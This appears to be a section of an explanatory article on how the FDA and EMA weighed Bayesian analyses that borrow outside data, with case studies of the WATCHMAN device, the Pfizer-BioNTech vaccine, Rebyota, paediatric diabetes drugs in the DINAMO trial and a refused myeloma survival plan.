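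Borrowing data from an earlier trial does not guarantee that a new trial will succeed, as the WATCHMAN device shows. The device closes off a pouch in the heart where clots can form in people with an irregular heartbeat, so that they can stop taking the blood thinner warfarin. Its second trial, PREVAIL, borrowed data from the first at half weight. David Holmes and colleagues reported in 2014 that the combined rate of strokes, other clots, and cardiovascular or unexplained deaths with the device was 1.07 times the rate with warfarin (95% credible interval 0.57 to 1.89). The upper limit of the interval had to be below 1.75, so the trial missed this criterion, though it met another on later strokes and clots. An FDA advisory panel voted 7 to 6 that the device had not been shown to be effective, but the agency approved it in March 2015 for patients with a good reason to avoid warfarin.

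### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial has probably the best-known Bayesian trial analysis, which used almost no information from outside the trial. Fernando Polack and colleagues reported it in December 2020. The trial randomised about 43,500 people to the vaccine or placebo. The vaccine had to show an efficacy above 30%, meaning that it prevented more than 30% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

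The two groups were the same size, so an efficacy of 30% would produce 0.7 cases in the vaccine group for every case in the placebo group, which puts 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%, of all cases in the vaccine group. The statisticians' prior for the vaccine group's share of cases was a beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 1, which has an average of 41% and carries about as much information as 1.7 cases. Before the trial, it gave a 54% probability that the efficacy was above 30%.

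At the final analysis, the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30% had to be above 0.986. The statisticians chose this threshold to keep the Type I error rate at 2.5% despite several planned looks at the data. Among people with no sign of earlier infection, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Adding these to the prior gives a beta distribution with parameters 8.7 and 163. The estimated efficacy was 95.0%, with a credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%, and the probability that it exceeded 30% was above 0.9999.

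A uniform prior would have changed the interval only slightly, to about 90.1% to 97.5%. Even a strongly sceptical prior, equivalent to 100 imaginary cases split evenly between the groups, would have given an efficacy estimate of about 73% and made it practically certain that efficacy was above 30%.

The prior would hardly have mattered in a closer trial either. The protocol allowed for a final analysis at 164 cases, in which the vaccine would have passed with up to 53 cases in the vaccine group, and a uniform prior gives the same limit.

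Britain, the United States and the European Union all authorised the vaccine in December 2020, which shows that regulators will accept a posterior probability as the main result of a major trial. These decisions are weak evidence of how regulators treat priors, because accepting the result did not require trusting the prior.

### Rebyota

The FDA's decision on Rebyota depended much more on outside data. The manufacturer, Rebiotix, first planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 people each. Recruitment was difficult because few people want to risk a placebo when they can get a similar treatment elsewhere, and the FDA already tolerated unapproved treatments made from donated stool. The FDA and Rebiotix therefore agreed on one phase 3 trial that borrowed data from a phase 2 trial (Adewuni and Gao, 2022, *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*).

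The phase 2 trial had randomised 133 people to two doses of Rebyota, two doses of placebo, or one of each. Its main comparison, two doses against placebo, was not statistically significant. The phase 3 trial tested a single dose, so the statisticians borrowed data from the phase 2 trial's one-dose and placebo groups. Their hierarchical model, of the kind described earlier, borrowed more when success rates in the two trials were similar. Success meant no return of the infection within eight weeks.

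| | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 2, as borrowed | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |
| Phase 3 alone | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Bayesian model | 70.6% | 57.5% | 13.1 points |

The model's credible interval for the difference ran from 2.3 to 24.0 points, and the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo was 0.991. With a flat prior, the phase 3 data alone would give only about 0.92.

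The FDA had set two probability thresholds, and Rebyota passed only the lower one. A probability above 0.9750 counted as one successful trial, while one above 0.9993 would have been convincing enough to replace the two separate successful trials the agency usually expects.

Borrowing increased the estimated benefit almost entirely by lowering the estimated success rate on placebo, from 62.4% to 57.5%. This is a weak point, since the phase 2 placebo patients may have done worse because they were sicker. Most patients needed at least two recurrences of the infection to join the phase 2 trial, while one was enough for phase 3. Averaging the two trials' treatment differences, weighted by precision, avoids mixing the placebo groups. This gives a benefit of about 11.6 percentage points and a probability of about 0.98, so Rebyota would still have passed the lower threshold, but by less.

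The FDA chose both thresholds to match conventional error rates in a trial without borrowing, so borrowing made the real chance of a false success higher. As a rough guide, if the statisticians had combined the two differences at full weight, an ineffective product would have passed about 12% of the time, given the phase 2 results. The figure for the hierarchical model would be somewhat different.

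After the results were in, the FDA also asked for the phase 3 definitions of the analysis groups to be applied to both trials. The two trials had defined these groups differently, for example in how they treated people who dropped out. According to the FDA (2022) briefing document for its advisers, the aim was to make the trials more comparable. The change moved the probability from 0.986 to 0.991. Changing an analysis after seeing the results is normally a bad sign, but both numbers lie between the two thresholds.

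The advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness, and 12 to 4 with one abstention that they supported safety. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022) record that some members doubted the statistical robustness of the result because the phase 3 trial was small. Others thought that even a modest benefit would matter to patients who had run out of options. The estimated probability that Rebyota raised the success rate by more than 5 percentage points was 0.93, but the probability that it raised the rate by more than 10 points was only 0.72.

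The FDA then had to decide whether one trial's worth of statistical evidence was enough. Its reviewers considered the seriousness of the disease, the shortage of treatments, the difficulty of running placebo trials, and similar success rates in other studies (Wang, 2022, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*). The agency approved Rebyota on November 30, 2022. Health Canada also authorised it (*Regulatory Decision Summary for Rebyota*).

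The other studies were much weaker evidence. One, as Wang notes, had no concurrent placebo group and compared patients who received Rebyota with patients in old medical records who had taken antibiotics. Treatment succeeded in 78.9% of the Rebyota patients and 30.7% of the patients in the records. In the phase 3 trial, treatment succeeded in 62.4% of patients on placebo, about twice the rate in the records, so borrowing those records as a control group would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. The reviewers treated the study only as supporting evidence.

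### Two diabetes drugs in children

The FDA requested that a Bayesian analysis be added to the DINAMO trial. The trial randomised 158 people aged 10 to 17 with type 2 diabetes to empagliflozin, linagliptin or placebo. The main outcome was the change after 26 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. The company, Boehringer Ingelheim, had planned for 85% power to detect a reduction of 0.55 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 0.9 between patients.

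In November 2021, the FDA warned that other trials in children had found more variation. A blinded check showed a standard deviation of 1.65, which cut the trial's power to about 40%. The company declined to enlarge the trial, arguing that empagliflozin's effect was probably larger than it had assumed. The FDA accepted this but asked for a supplementary Bayesian analysis.

Empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by 0.84 points more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.50. This result was enough for Tu and Ghosh (2023), in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, to recommend approval. The Bayesian analysis gave a similar estimate of 0.95 points and a probability of a benefit above 0.999, but it was only an appendix to the review. The FDA's *Clinical Review* recommended the drug for patients aged 10 and over, and the European Union also extended its use to that age group in 2023.

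For linagliptin, the statisticians tried two informative priors. One came from the pharmacometric model of adults described earlier. It was mixed with a vague prior and given a weight of 0.65, according to PSI's *DINAMO Bayesian Analysis* (2023), slides from a statisticians' conference. The vague prior held only as much information as one patient would provide, according to Sailer and Tartakovsky's *Bayesian borrowing for pediatric extrapolation*.

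The other prior came from two trials of sitagliptin, a drug of the same class, in children. These are the results, with reductions in HbA1c as positive numbers:

| Analysis of linagliptin | Estimated reduction | 95% interval | Probability of a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINAMO alone | 0.34 | −0.30 to 0.99 | About 0.85, with a flat prior |
| With the prior from the adult model | 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.92 | 0.98 |
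| With the prior from sitagliptin in children | 0.28 | −0.09 to 0.69 | About 0.92 |

Linagliptin passed with the prior based on adult data but failed with the other prior. The company could have reported a success if it had submitted only the first analysis.

Both priors were still influential. Without a prior, DINAMO would have needed to be about 2.2 times as large to give an interval as narrow as the one with the adult model, and about 2.7 times as large to match the one with the sitagliptin data. The adult model's prior therefore contributed slightly more information than the trial did.

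In their separate review of linagliptin, Tu and Ghosh considered the sitagliptin analysis more reliable because its result changed little when they varied the weight of the prior. They concluded that DINAMO had not shown that linagliptin works in children. Stability alone is not a strong reason to trust an analysis, since a bad prior that happens to agree with the trial would also give stable results. But the sitagliptin data had the further advantage of coming from children, who respond differently to placebo than adults do. An adult model could easily miss that difference.

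The company asked only to describe the trial in linagliptin's US product information, not for permission to market the drug for children. The FDA's reviewers supported this request. Shimy (2023), in *Clinical Review*, therefore lists no recommended use in children.

The EMA found that children's bodies absorb and remove linagliptin much as adults' do. This supports one assumption behind the prior based on adults, but it does not show that the drug lowers blood sugar equally well in both groups. The European product information states that the trial did not establish efficacy in patients aged 10 to 17, and advises against giving them linagliptin. Neither agency approved the drug for children, despite the favourable Bayesian result.

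James Travis of the FDA told the EMA workshop that retrospective analyses of earlier paediatric diabetes trials suggested that borrowing information from adults could have led to better decisions. The FDA now recommends Bayesian analyses for new trials of this kind. DINAMO is a good reason to require at least two priors from different sources. Sailer and Nock (2025), in *Bridging Disciplines with ICH M15*, have since used the trial as a case study in testing the assumptions behind such a prior.

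### A disagreement and a refusal

At the same EMA workshop, participants discussed a Bayesian result that the FDA had accepted and the EMA had not. The published summary does not name the product or give the EMA's reasons. It suggests only that the agencies interpreted the prior information differently and trusted it to different degrees. Outside readers therefore cannot tell which agency was right, or whether both had received the same analysis.

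*ICH-M15 for Bayesian Modelling* (Mielke, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rejected survival analysis mentioned earlier in more detail, but does not name the drugs. Two development programmes for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, were running at the same time, with largely the same kinds of patients and partly the same comparison treatment. Each trial was large enough to measure how long patients lived before their cancer got worse. Measuring overall survival would take much longer, because half of such patients live for more than about 40 months.

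The planners wanted each trial to borrow survival data from the other's control group. They would weight the patients to make the groups comparable, and a Bayesian model would borrow less if the groups' results differed. This looks like a favourable case for borrowing, and the slides include the question "When to implement borrowing, if not for this case?" The trials ran at the same time, so care would not have improved between them, and each drug would already have passed a test on its own data before the survival analysis.

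The FDA and the EMA declined to accept it as the main analysis of survival, for three reasons:

- Patients might receive different treatments after their cancer worsened, and those treatments could affect how long they lived.
- The two trials' patients might differ in ways that the weighting did not correct.
- Two drugs compared with the same control patients could both look effective by mistake.

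The last problem arises even if the patients are perfectly comparable. Suppose two trials of equal size, each testing a useless drug, pool their control groups completely. If the control patients happen to do badly, both drugs look good. Pooling more than quadruples the chance that both pass a conventional test, from 0.06% to about 0.27%, and regulators might mistake the second success for independent confirmation.

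Mielke and colleagues replied that approval would not depend on the survival analysis, so the main harm from a mistake would be a false survival claim in the product information. That is still serious, because survival is often what matters most to patients choosing a cancer treatment. But a correct analysis could reveal a survival benefit sooner or warn of a harm. The two programmes later changed for other reasons and the plan was dropped, so the agencies never saw how similar the control groups were.

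Another proposal at the workshop would borrow treatment effects instead of control patients. Cardiovascular trials are usually large enough to measure a drug's effect on heart attacks and strokes together, but too small to measure its effect on deaths separately. Simon Wandel and Anastasia Lesogor suggested combining the effect on deaths across trials in related groups of patients. They reported that this could raise power from about 50% to 79% without increasing the Type I error rate. Pooling can do this if the error rate covers chance variation in both trials and the drug has no effect in either. Kopp-Schneider's proof, described earlier, doesn't rule this out because it applies once the other trial's results are fixed.

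Some companies never get as far as a trial. *Opportunities and Challenges of using Bayesian Methods to support Regulatory Decision Making* (Best, Bratton and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to borrow results from a trial outside the European Union for a rare disease. The company had compared the populations and planned simulations to limit bias. Regulators replied that the approach "may not guarantee extrapolatability to EU population". Read literally, that standard can't be met with any amount of data, since extrapolation is never guaranteed. Best and colleagues reasonably ask what information would have been enough.

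### Pilot programmes and slow uptake

To try to give companies an answer earlier, the FDA offers extra meetings about unusual designs through its Complex Innovative Trial Design programme, which began as a pilot in 2018. In return, the FDA may publish parts of a design before it has approved the drug, so that other companies can learn from it. Dionne Price and John Scott of the FDA reported in 2021 that all the designs selected by then used Bayesian methods.

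The FDA draft describes two of these designs. One would use past trials of an existing drug to help test a new one in children with multiple sclerosis. The other would use data from trials in several types of epilepsy to help test a drug in a rare type. Both are proposals, and neither shows that a Bayesian result led to an approval.

A later FDA project is meant to build experience with Bayesian analyses in phase 3 trials. Participants at the EMA workshop said few companies had joined at first, though recent changes might attract more. The workshop summary gives no numbers.

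Companies and regulators each have reasons to wait for the other. A 2023 survey by Clark and colleagues, which Best and colleagues cite, asked people in drug development why there were not more Bayesian trials. Respondents ranked researchers' unfamiliarity with the methods and a lack of clear guidance from regulators among the biggest barriers. Workshop participants also described resistance inside drug companies, where managers expect regulators to object. If companies therefore submit few Bayesian trials, reviewers get little practice and have few precedents to publish.

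Bayesian designs that borrow no information may be an easier place to start. The Glo-BNHL trial tests several drugs, each without a control group, in children whose B-cell lymphoma has returned or resisted treatment. Only about 30 such children a year worldwide could take part. After 15 patients, a drug goes forward if there is at least an 80% probability that its response rate exceeds a set target. After 30 patients, the required probability rises to 95%. The organisers consulted the EMA and the FDA and changed the protocol in response. The design doesn't require anyone to accept an informative prior, but the choice of target becomes very important because there is no control group.

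According to the FDA's announcement, the agency published its Bayesian draft partly to meet a commitment to industry in the agreement under which companies pay fees for drug reviews. The draft's examples reflect a short record, since Rebyota is the only approved product among them whose main analysis is described as borrowing from an earlier trial.

### Comparing the decisions

| Case | Role of the Bayesian analysis | Outside information | Evidence from the trial alone | Decision |
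| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Main | Worth 1.7 cases | Overwhelming | Authorised |
| WATCHMAN | Main | Earlier trial at half weight | Inconclusive | Approved despite a missed criterion |
| Rebyota | Main | 82 phase 2 patients | Suggestive | Approved |
| Empagliflozin in children | Supportive | Model of adults | Significant | Approved |
| Linagliptin in children | Supportive | Two priors that disagreed | Not significant | No use in children |
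| Myeloma survival | Proposed as main | Control patients from a parallel trial | None yet | Refused as main analysis |

Rebyota seems to be the only case in which borrowing turned a failed test into a successful one that supported approval. The vaccine and empagliflozin would have passed without it, and WATCHMAN missed its criterion even with borrowing.

The source of the borrowed data mattered more to the decisions than the amount. Rebyota's borrowed data came from a randomised phase 2 trial of the same product at the same dose, in similar adults. For linagliptin, the statisticians had to borrow from either the same drug in adults or a different drug in children. The amounts also differed, as the phase 2 trial supplied about a quarter of the patients in the Rebyota analysis, while the priors for linagliptin outweighed the new trial's data. But linagliptin failed with the prior that the FDA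 trusted more, so a smaller prior would not obviously have changed the result.

Medical need probably also helped Rebyota. Patients with repeated infections had few options, and another placebo trial would have been hard to run. Children with diabetes also had few drugs, but empagliflozin had succeeded in the same trial, which made it harder to justify accepting weaker evidence for linagliptin. The refused myeloma plan concerned a secondary result in trials that could be analysed conventionally after a longer wait.

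These cases are a biased sample of what companies propose, because when a company asks for advice on a design and the regulator objects, both usually keep the exchange confidential. The myeloma refusal became public only because company statisticians chose to present it. Regulators could give later applicants a much better idea of what they will accept by publishing refused designs and the reasons for refusal, without the product names.
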